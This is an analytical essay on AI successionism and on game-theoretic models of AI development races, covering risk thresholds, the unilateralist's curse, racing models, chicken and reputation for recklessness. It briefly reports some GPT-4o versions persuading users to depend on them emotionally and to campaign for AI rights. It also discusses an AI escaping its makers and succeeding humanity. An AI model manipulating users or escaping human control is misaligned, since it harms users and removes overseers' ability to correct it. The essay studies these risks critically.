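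Some successionists at the symposium didn't assume that everyone would agree. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct both its own evolution and ours. The biologist accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition.

A successionist might say that nobody consents to evolution or to being replaced by the next generation. These examples show that replacement can happen without wrongdoing, but not that a company may bring it about on purpose, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't excuse killing them.

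### An unconscious or unworthy successor

Most of the arguments for replacement depend on the successor being conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Shiller assumes the successor would be conscious and says he can't defend the assumption properly in his article. He argues briefly that if artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, it should be possible to build creatures that act as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that they also feel as we do. This argument may be right for a machine that copies the brain closely, but it is much weaker for a language model trained to predict human writing, because such a model would talk about feelings whether it had any or not.

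Even a conscious successor might have a miserable life, or want things that nobody would admire. Shiller's second assumption, that people can easily leave out the vices, amounts to assuming that developers have solved most of the problem Hubinger's team works on. He imagines successors designed by people who are in full control and take their time, whereas an AI that escaped from its makers during a race would have whatever traits the race had produced. His argument therefore supports putting a higher value on safe success, which would let people design good successors later, but gives little reason to value a catastrophe.

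Kulveit thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good. He adds that a successor could persuade people to accept it without deserving to replace them. Some versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, and he assumes his readers wouldn't want GPT-4o to run the future.

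These doubts bring the threshold down quickly. Suppose B would value a worthy successor's world at 60 and any other AI-only world at 0.

| Chance that the successor is worthy | Expected value of an AI-only world | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 50% |
| 50% | 30 | 29% |
| 25% | 15 | 24% |
| 10% | 6 | 21% |
| 0% | 0 | 20% |

If B is only half sure that the successor would be worthy, most of the rise in B's threshold from 20% to 50% disappears. The table also leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering machines. If B values that future at −100, a 15% chance of it cancels out a 25% chance of a worthy successor, and the threshold returns to 20%.

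A successionist who wants a conscious, flourishing successor but admits not knowing how to create one should be nearly as cautious as everyone else. The successionists who should accept very high risks are those confident of getting such a successor and those who, like Verdon, would be satisfied with almost any intelligence.

Waiting also has an advantage for people who are unsure whether AI should replace humanity. Kulveit points out that people could still become much wiser, individually and together, and might choose some form of handover after long reflection. If they kept control, they could still arrange their replacement after deciding it was right, but nobody would be left to correct a replacement that turned out to be wrong. A successionist could reply that humanity may destroy itself with other weapons while it reflects, leaving no intelligence at all.

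### How common the view is

A claim circulates online that 5% to 10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humanity. It seems to come from a social media post by Critch, who recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that it would be morally okay, and about another 5% argued that it would be good.

This is one man's memory of private conversations, and he gave no count. If he had spoken to 200 people, for example, 5% would be ten of them. The people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher also aren't a random sample of the field. Some may have been testing an argument or enjoying the shock, and others may have meant a gentle handover in the distant future. His recollection is decent evidence that such people aren't extremely rare in the field, but it can't support a percentage for AI developers in general. No published survey appears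 to have asked them.

The press reports are also weak evidence of how common successionism is. Samuel writes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the New York symposium, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. She calls successionism "not a fringe view" and says it is becoming highly influential. But the event was invitation-only, and its topic was successors to humanity. Not everyone there accepted the label, and she could name only the main speakers because the organizers knew how the public would react. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella answered that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, the view is rare outside such gatherings.

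Acceptance of AI replacing humanity may matter less among ordinary staff than among the few people who decide whether to launch a system. A company of 5,000 could have 250 employees who hold this view without changing its plans, while one person at the top who held it could change them completely. None of the people now running the leading American labs has publicly said that human extinction would be acceptable. But an executive who thought so would have good reason to keep quiet, so their silence doesn't prove much.

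### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism appeals to people, whether or not it is true. He borrows a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will experience and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce errors, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that removes the clash can spread because it brings relief.

People who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they think of themselves as good people. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear a future without value, want to be on the winning side, and have grown up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, relieves all these tensions because it implies that the builders are heroes and the future will be good.

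The view that it is acceptable for AI to replace humanity is also easy to build from ideas people already hold. People can extend the argument against racism to call a preference for humans speciesist, and guilt about the environment can lead them to think humans deserve to disappear. Kulveit suggests that chatbots may spread softer versions of the view by talking to users about partnership and cosmic evolution, though he says the overall effect is unclear.

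He acknowledges that successionism is a less common way for builders to ease the discomfort. Most tell themselves that the risk is low, that it is better for the good guys to get there first, or that they need to be close to the work to make it safer.

One reader complained that Kulveit was psychoanalysing his opponents before answering them, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism. The complaint is partly fair, since a comforting belief can be true. Sutton and Shiller give reasons for their views, and whether those reasons are sound doesn't depend on what made them attractive.

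Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among, say, civil engineers. A survey could test this, but any difference it found could also arise because people who like the idea of artificial successors are more likely to build them.

### Wang's rejection of a handover

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, thought the idea of a handover worth opposing in public. In a statement on 22 November 2026, reported in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he said he wanted a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence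 Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

He therefore rejects the claims that a handover must come and that people should be content with it. But he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If that is true, a company that refuses a handover shouldn't build such a system, at least until somebody can imagine how to control it. Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had called for all labs to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. Fithian, the statistician who noticed that Wang hadn't promised to stop, wanted much more. Common Dreams quotes his alternative, which is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

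Wang could reject succession completely and still disagree with Fithian. Actor B originally assigned no value to a world without humans and still went ahead at a 10% risk.

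## How do different attitudes keep a race going?

Actor A can't escape the 10% risk that B and C are willing to run, and once they have started, staying out may no longer be A's better choice. A race can therefore continue and grow more dangerous even though everyone agrees on the danger and some racers wish it would stop.

### The most tolerant actor sets the minimum risk

Suppose a launch would carry a 60% risk today and safety research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. A would launch once the risk fell to 2%, B at 20% and C at 50%. If only A could build superintelligence, it would launch in about 32 years, and if only B could, in about ten. Since C can build it too, C launches in under two years, at a risk of 50%.

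A and B can't bring the risk below 50% by being careful themselves. If A pays for research that makes the risk fall faster, C launches sooner, still at 50%, unless the faster progress persuades C to wait for more. But anyone who is careless can push the risk above 50%.

Adding developers makes this problem worse even if the newcomers are no more reckless than the others. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, the average developer accepts a 25% risk however many there are. But the most tolerant of three developers accepts 37.5% on average, and the most tolerant of nine accepts 45%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these projects probably lack the computing power to matter today, and a reckless developer who can't build the technology doesn't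 set the minimum. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would allow many more of these projects to compete.

### The unilateralist's curse

Something similar can happen among people who all want the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. They showed that if each member acts on their own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is best.

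Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to release a system that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one lab releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten labs, it is 65%.

Armstrong (2016) starts from the "winner's curse" at auctions in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. A bidder who understands this can bid lower. Similarly, a lab that sees four well-meaning labs decline to release a system can suspect that its own judgment is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that people in this position should be less ready to act alone.

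This advice doesn't help with C. The five labs disagree about a fact, so each one's restraint is evidence for the others. A and B hold back because they value the outcomes differently from C. C already knows that, so C learns nothing new about the danger from their restraint. The labs would also regret the release once they understood its effects, whereas C gets the gamble C wanted. Whether a 50% risk is "too high" depends on whose threshold should count.

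In practice, mistaken judgments and different values probably occur together. Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to AI and point out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The least cautious developer could have the most optimistic estimate, the highest tolerance for risk, or both.

The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't support their principle. People who acted without society's consent have often done a lot of good. But history is a poor test for this danger, because nobody would be left to record a unilateral act that ended humanity.

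### How one racer draws in others

Suppose a lab values its own safe success at 100, a rival's at 70, and a world in which neither builds superintelligence at 90. The rival is a committed racer, who won't stop whatever others do, and its project alone creates a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the lab stays out, its expected utility is

0.90 × 70 = 63.

If it joins, the risk rises to 12%, and each side has an even chance of winning. Joining is worth

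0.88 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 70) = 74.8.

The lab joins the race, although it would much prefer the 90 it would get if both held back. If the rival stopped, racing alone at a 10% risk would also be worth 90, so the lab would gain nothing by breaking a truce.

A lab that valued the rival's success at 98 out of 100 would stay out, since staying out would be worth 88.2 and joining only 87.1. A lab would join if it valued the rival's success at less than about 95.7, meaning it preferred its own victory by more than about 4.3 points. The next table shows how much joining could raise the risk before the lab would rather stay out.

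| Worth of the rival's safe success | Worth of staying out | Highest total risk at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 88.2 | 10.9% |
| 90 | 81.0 | 14.7% |
| 70 | 63.0 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 45.0 | 40.0% |

If nobody else were building superintelligence, each of these labs would accept a risk of at most 10%, because each values a world without superintelligence at 90. Once the rival is racing, the lab in the third row will join a race with a 25% risk, because staying out would still leave it with a 10% risk and certain defeat. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the lab likes to gamble.

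The lab may join the race even if it isn't sure that its rival is committed to racing. Suppose the rival might instead do whatever the lab does. Joining is worth 74.8 against either kind of rival, while holding back is worth 63 against a committed rival and 90 against one that would also stop. The lab joins if it puts the chance that the rival is committed above 56%. Two labs with the same values and the same estimate of the danger could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how likely the rival is to be committed.

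A lab that joins a race can draw in another. Suppose lab Y has joined lab X, the committed racer. Lab Z values its own success at 100. It trusts X, whose success it values at 98, but distrusts Y, whose success it values at 60. Z stayed out while only X was racing. Now that X and Y are racing at a 12% risk, staying out is worth 0.88 × 79, or 69.5, to Z. If Z joins, the risk rises to 14% and each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth 0.86 × 86, or 74.0. So Z joins too, and 4 of the 14 percentage points of risk come from Y and Z, which would have stayed out if X had.

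The founding of OpenAI in response to Google, and later of xAI, fits this pattern, though Musk might have started an AI company anyway.

### How a hostile runner-up makes the leader less safe

A racing lab also has to choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, which many later writers have extended. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

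Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. The lab that valued its rival's success at 70 out of 100 has an enmity of 0.3.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score and is worth almost s − Δ. It prefers to cut when

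s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety without being undercut.

A team with a lead of 0.1 is ahead by a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the enmity is 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. The technology, the lead and everyone's beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases.

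Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. But the derivation above uses only the runner-up's enmity, so it also applies when the teams' enmities differ. The leader's enmity makes no difference, because the leader never wants to concede. A trailing team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so conceding would produce a more dangerous AI. Even a leader who doesn't care who wins would cut its safety to 0.125 to stay ahead of a runner-up with an enmity of 0.8.

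A more distant team can force the leader to cut safety further than the closest team does. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of a team with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.2 ahead of another with an enmity of 0.8. The nearer team would allow a safety level of 0.5, but the more distant one allows only 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ (mu). The next table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, so the largest possible gap in capability equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Within each row, all teams have the same enmity.

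| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are the most careful. If one of n such teams lowers its safety, s, by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). A team that knows it is just behind has much more to gain from a small cut, and the leader has to respond.

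The race makes all the teams worse off. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, two teams with an enmity of 1 and full information each get an average payoff of one sixth. They would each get one half if both always took full precautions.

### Identical firms can race too

A race doesn't require different attitudes. Gan's three labs were identical, and so are the two firms that the economists Fudenberg and Koh model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from zero to full speed, and can see what the other has built. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI developed at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

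In one example, safety research moves at half speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed, and falls at a rate of 1 when its rival does. The firms' choices depend on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing just as bad for a firm as the actual, changing rate does.

If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Racing together makes each firm's profit grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1), or 0.5, than keeping pace with safety research would, and this outweighs the danger. If the effective hazard is above 1, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and endless racing is not. A leading firm that slows to that pace while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of ½ × 2, or 1. When the effective hazard is higher than this, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

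When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace. At 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race forever, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so each will race if it expects the other to. In this assurance game, a change in the firms' expectations of each other is enough to change the outcome, even if their values and their estimate of the danger stay the same.

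Below 0.5, by contrast, both firms are doing what they prefer. The public may prefer something else, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. Two firms with identical attitudes can therefore keep racing when most other people would want them to stop.

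### Patience and hidden progress

The race can also end if both firms become more patient. In the same example, the rate of disaster rises as the firms get further ahead of safety research, so the worst danger comes late, and patient firms give it more weight. The next table uses the model's formulas to compare different discount rates, with the same technology and profits. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters.

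| Discount rate | Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pace |
| 3 | 0.90 | Race or pace |
| 10 | 0.33 | Race |

Impatience made some of Bostrom's planners less inclined to hurry, because most of their benefits lay centuries away. It encourages Fudenberg and Koh's firms to race, because they collect extra profits immediately while the danger builds up later. Whether impatient actors hurry therefore depends on whether the benefits or the danger comes first.

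When Fudenberg and Koh allow the firms' profits to differ, the least cautious firm again decides the outcome. As long as the rate of disaster is never too high, the firms can keep pacing permanently only if each prefers it to racing. Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.6 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. A firm with the profits described above gains 0.5 from joint racing, so it prefers to pace. Another firm loses profit at a rate of 0.5, instead of 1, when its rival advances at full speed. It gains ½ × (2 − 0.5), or 0.75, from joint racing, so it prefers to race. The firms therefore can't keep pacing, although they agree on the danger and one of them prefers to pace.

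In this example, the firm that wants to race is the one its rival's progress hurts less. If rivals hurt each other badly, a joint slowdown is more attractive, because when both race, each cancels most of the other's gains. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity always increases the danger. Lost profit and enmity aren't the same thing, but fierce competition can also give firms a reason to cooperate if each can see and respond to what the other does.

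Hidden progress weakens that reason. In another version of the model, each firm's new systems stay secret for a fixed time before release, so a firm that breaks the truce can build a lead before its rival notices. If both firms have the original profits and the rate of disaster is 0.9, the truce holds only if secrecy lasts no longer than a firm racing alone would need to raise its profits 3.4-fold. If the rate is 0.6, the limit is the time the firm would need to raise them by 19%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

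More information therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the latter, teams choose a safety level once, and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to choose a lower one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and a firm has less reason to cheat if its rival will notice and race in response.

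### Copying whoever is ahead

Developers can also slip into a race without any strategic calculation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Those who ignore safety work faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may lose everything in an accident.

If the final prize is large and close, developers as a group do better with precautions once the risk of an accident exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, because the extra speed from skipping them no longer makes up for the losses. But a careless developer who competes with a careful one takes the whole prize if no accident happens, so carelessness spreads as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers who all want the same prize and face the same risk end up worse off by copying one another. These figures count only the developers' own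 gains and losses, so harm to the public could make precautions worthwhile at a much lower risk.

Some differences between developers can reduce the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varied who competes with whom in the same model. Putting the developers on a grid, where each had the same number of rivals, made almost no difference. When a few developers had many rivals and most had few, unsafe development became much less common. The developers differed in how many rivals they had, not in their attitudes, so the result doesn't show that a mixture of cautious and reckless labs would be safer.

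### When a state would rather pause

Governments face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that each would rather race whatever the other does. In their model, two states can each race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution but may still build superintelligence first. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control its AI. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, the rival's at 1 − W, and a loss of control at −C.

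Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1, and a slight lead in capability gives a state a good but uncertain chance of winning. By the model's formulas, once C reaches 1.59, a state should pause if its rival pauses, and once C reaches 8.86, it should pause even if its rival races. The next table shows these values of C on the scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a state's own safe success is worth 100.

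| Cost of losing control (C) | Worth of the rival's safe success | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Below 61 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | 61 to 90 | Do what the rival does |
| Above 8.86 | Above 90 | Pause whatever the rival does |

Roussel and colleagues say that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a loss of control to be worse than a victory is good. This is only a difference of scale, because an enmity of W/(1 + C) describes the same preferences. A more important difference is what the actors can choose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equally capable and have any enmity end up taking no precautions, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can only stay fully safe or accept a 15% risk, and that step may be too large to be worth taking. Real governments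 probably don't face such a coarse choice, because a government could announce a pause and then quietly relax it a little at a time.

States also pause more readily when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two values of C that separate the rows of the table drop to 0.81 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues note the same finding in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who study how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. Fudenberg and Koh also mention a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which competitors race to adopt a risky technology and can learn more by waiting.

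States with the same attitude can choose differently if one is ahead. Suppose C is 2 for both states, so that each would copy the other's choice if they were equally capable. If one has a lead somewhat larger than the boost from racing, it does best to pause even if the other races. The trailing state does best to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The two would swap choices if they swapped positions, even though the trailing state may look reckless and the leader responsible.

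Roussel and colleagues argue that C, the perceived cost of losing control, is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But much of this evidence is about how likely people think a disaster is, or how much they worry about it, whereas C measures how bad they think it would be. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

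The model gives both states the same C, and the paper leaves differing beliefs about C to later work. But each state's best choice depends only on its own C and on what the other does, so the same formulas cover states with different values of C. Suppose two equally capable states agree on the 15% risk, but C is 1 for a hawkish state and 5 for a cautious one. Two cautious states could both pause, and neither would have a reason to start racing. The hawkish state races whatever the other does. If the cautious state pauses, the hawkish one wins 82% of the time, and the risk of losing control is 12%. If the cautious state races too, the risk rises to 15%, but its chance of winning rises from 18% to 50%. The cautious state therefore races, and would pause only if it thought the hawkish state's victory was worth at least 90% as much as its own.

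## Does it pay to look reckless?

The cautious state in the last example joined the race because it expected the hawkish state to keep going whatever happened. The hawkish state's determination therefore reduced its own chance of winning from 82% to 50%. In other conflicts, a reputation for never stopping makes rivals give way, so even an actor who would like to stop has a reason to look like a committed racer.

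### Chicken and the missing steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who is convinced the other won't swerve does best to swerve.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why having fewer choices can help in a conflict. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. This works only if the enemy sees the bridge burn and still has time to change its plans.

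In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described how a skilled driver might play chicken. He gets into the car drunk, wearing dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is going fast. An opponent who is watching has to swerve. Kahn added that the driver has a problem if the opponent isn't watching, or has thrown out his own wheel.

Schelling also pointed out that a government can threaten to raise the risk of disaster instead of threatening to cause one deliberately. Most people wouldn't believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but they might believe that a government would take steps that could lead to war by accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." A government could make this kind of threat by speeding up a dangerous AI project, because that would raise the probability of catastrophe.

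### A reputation for never yielding

Someone who hasn't thrown away the steering wheel may still gain by looking as if he had. David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) showed how in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, with the example of a chain store that has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

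In the last town, the chain has no future competitors to frighten, so it shares the market with a local firm that enters. The local firm in the second-to-last town foresees this and knows that a price war would deter nobody, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain's threats never work.

Kreps and Wilson then supposed that the local firms see a small chance that the chain's owner always fights. In that case, an ordinary owner gains by fighting early, because each price war makes the remaining firms more afraid that he will always fight.

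Even a very small suspicion that the owner always fights is enough to keep local firms out. Suppose a local firm gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, so it stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. With one town left, only an owner who always fights would start a price war, so the suspicion has to exceed one half. With two towns left, an ordinary owner also fights some of the time, just often enough that a price war would raise the last firm's suspicion to one half. The total chance of a price war is then twice the suspicion, so the suspicion only has to exceed one quarter. Each additional town halves this threshold. With ten towns left it is 1 in 1,024, so a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 keeps every firm out until only nine towns remain.

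The owner's trick depends on facing many opponents and surviving the early fights. A government that proved its recklessness by racing to superintelligence might not survive to use its reputation. It could instead build that reputation in smaller disputes, such as those over tariffs, but its rival would then have to believe that a government willing to risk a trade war is also willing to risk extinction.

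### Two games that differ only in the payoffs from racing

The next table gives one player's payoffs in chicken and in an assurance game. Holding back pays the same in both.

| What happens | Payoff in chicken | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The player holds back and the other races | 2 | 2 |
| The player races and the other holds back | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both race | 0 | 2.5 |

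Suppose a rival believes that a government will race with probability q. In either game, the rival's expected payoff from holding back is 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q.

Holding back has an expected payoff of 3 − q in both games. In chicken, racing has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 1/3. In the assurance game, racing has an expected payoff of 2.8(1 − q) + 2.5q, or 2.8 − 0.3q, so racing is better when q is above 2/7, or about 29%.

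Suppose the government's leader makes a fierce speech that raises q from 20% to 40%. In chicken, the rival now holds back instead of racing, so the government can race alone and get 4. In the assurance game, the rival now races instead of holding back. The government can then get at most 2.5, by racing too, although both sides would have got 3 if the leader had kept quiet.

Even in chicken, a commitment can go wrong. If neither side can commit itself, then in the symmetrical solution each races a third of the time. Both race one time in nine, and each gets about 2.67 on average. A side that commits gets 4 if its rival sees and respects the commitment, but 0 if the rival misses it or answers with a commitment of its own. Committing is therefore better than that average only if it fails less than a third of the time.

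A government may also misjudge its rival's payoffs. Suppose it has chicken payoffs itself and could have a truce worth 3. Looking reckless yields 4 if the rival also has chicken payoffs, but 0 if the rival has assurance payoffs, because such a rival will race in response. Giving up the truce makes sense only if the government is more than 75% sure that its rival has chicken payoffs.

### When giving way brings no safety

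A driver who swerves in a game of chicken saves his own life, but a lab or government that drops out of an AI race removes only the danger its own project would have added, and the rival's project may still end in catastrophe. This makes it harder to frighten anyone out of the race. For example, the lab that joined a committed racer in the previous section would have stayed out only if joining had raised the risk from 10% to more than about 26%.

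None of the contests between states that Roussel and colleagues describe is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A trailing state sometimes races alone while the leader pauses, but it gains nothing by looking reckless, because the leader would have paused anyway.

This result depends partly on the model's assumption that a second racer adds little danger. A state that races and wins runs the same 15% risk whether or not its rival also raced. The payoffs would look more like chicken if two racing states were likely to bomb each other's data centres and start a nuclear war, while a state racing alone would not be attacked. A state could then avert a war by giving way, though its rival's AI could still be dangerous.

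### Racing beside a possible committed racer

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, apply Kreps and Wilson's idea to AI companies. In their earlier model, firms could change speed at any time. In this one, two firms develop their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. While either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so stopping makes nobody safer unless both firms stop.

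Each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and it doesn't know which type its rival is. If the rival stops, the firm finds out only after a delay of uncertain length.

In the paper's main numerical example, each firm gets 10 per unit of current profit if both stop at once. If both race forever, each gets 1.18, because it earns growing profits for a while before the disaster. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets only 0.74. A rational firm that knew its rival was crazy would therefore race, so this is an assurance game.

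Rational firms can end the race either by both stopping on a date that each expects the other to keep, or by one stopping first and hoping that its rival is rational and will follow once it finds out. What they do depends on how much they trust each other. The figures in the next table come from the paper's formulas and assume that news of a stop takes, on average, twice as long to arrive as a race takes to end in disaster.

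| Probability that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | May stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever if trust is high |

In the middle zone, each firm is willing to stop on a shared date but not to stop first, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Above 17.4%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms never stop then falls quickly as trust grows. That chance is at most 4.4% if each firm thinks the other is equally likely to be rational or crazy.

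Better information can make things worse before it makes them better. In the next table, each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. Delays are given as multiples of the average time from the start of a race to disaster.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 4 | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
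| 1 | Race until disaster |
| 0.5 | Race forever with a probability of at most 90% |
| None | Race forever with a probability of at most 30% |

When news is slow, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk of disaster, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. When news is faster, waiting for proof is less risky, so each firm is tempted to wait, and then neither stops. Stopping first is the better choice only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will find out and follow almost at once.

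As the delay shrinks to nothing, a firm is willing to stop first if the odds that its rival is rational are at least about 0.049, a probability of about 4.7%. A firm could be 95% sure that its rival was crazy and still find it worthwhile to stop, because it loses only 0.44 by stopping alone and gains 8.8 if both stop. If its trust falls below 4.7%, neither firm can be saved, even with instant and perfect news of what its rival does.

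The 4.7% figure is specific to this example. If disaster came at 60% of the assumed rate, the same formula would give about 13%, because racing would be more profitable and stopping alone would give up more. At either rate, a rational firm gains nothing by pretending to be crazy. If the rival believes it, the firm gets 1.18 instead of the 10 it could have had. If news is slow, as in the table of trust levels, the firm can lose out without fully convincing its rival, because a rival who is 92% sure the firm is crazy will race.

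Fudenberg and Koh note that their results could change if firms could restart after stopping. The threat of restarting might then sustain an early truce, though similar threats could also prolong a race.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Political scientists have studied whether looking reckless works between governments. They call the idea the madman theory, a name that comes from President Nixon. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969 he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert that he expected the Soviet Union to notice. He hoped that Soviet leaders would be frightened into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions, but American troops kept fighting in Vietnam until 1973.

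In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reviewed the historical record, including Nixon and Trump, and concluded that acting like a madman usually fails. The other side may not understand the message, or may think the leader is bluffing. Even a government that believes the threat may refuse to give in, because it can't trust a madman to leave it alone afterwards.

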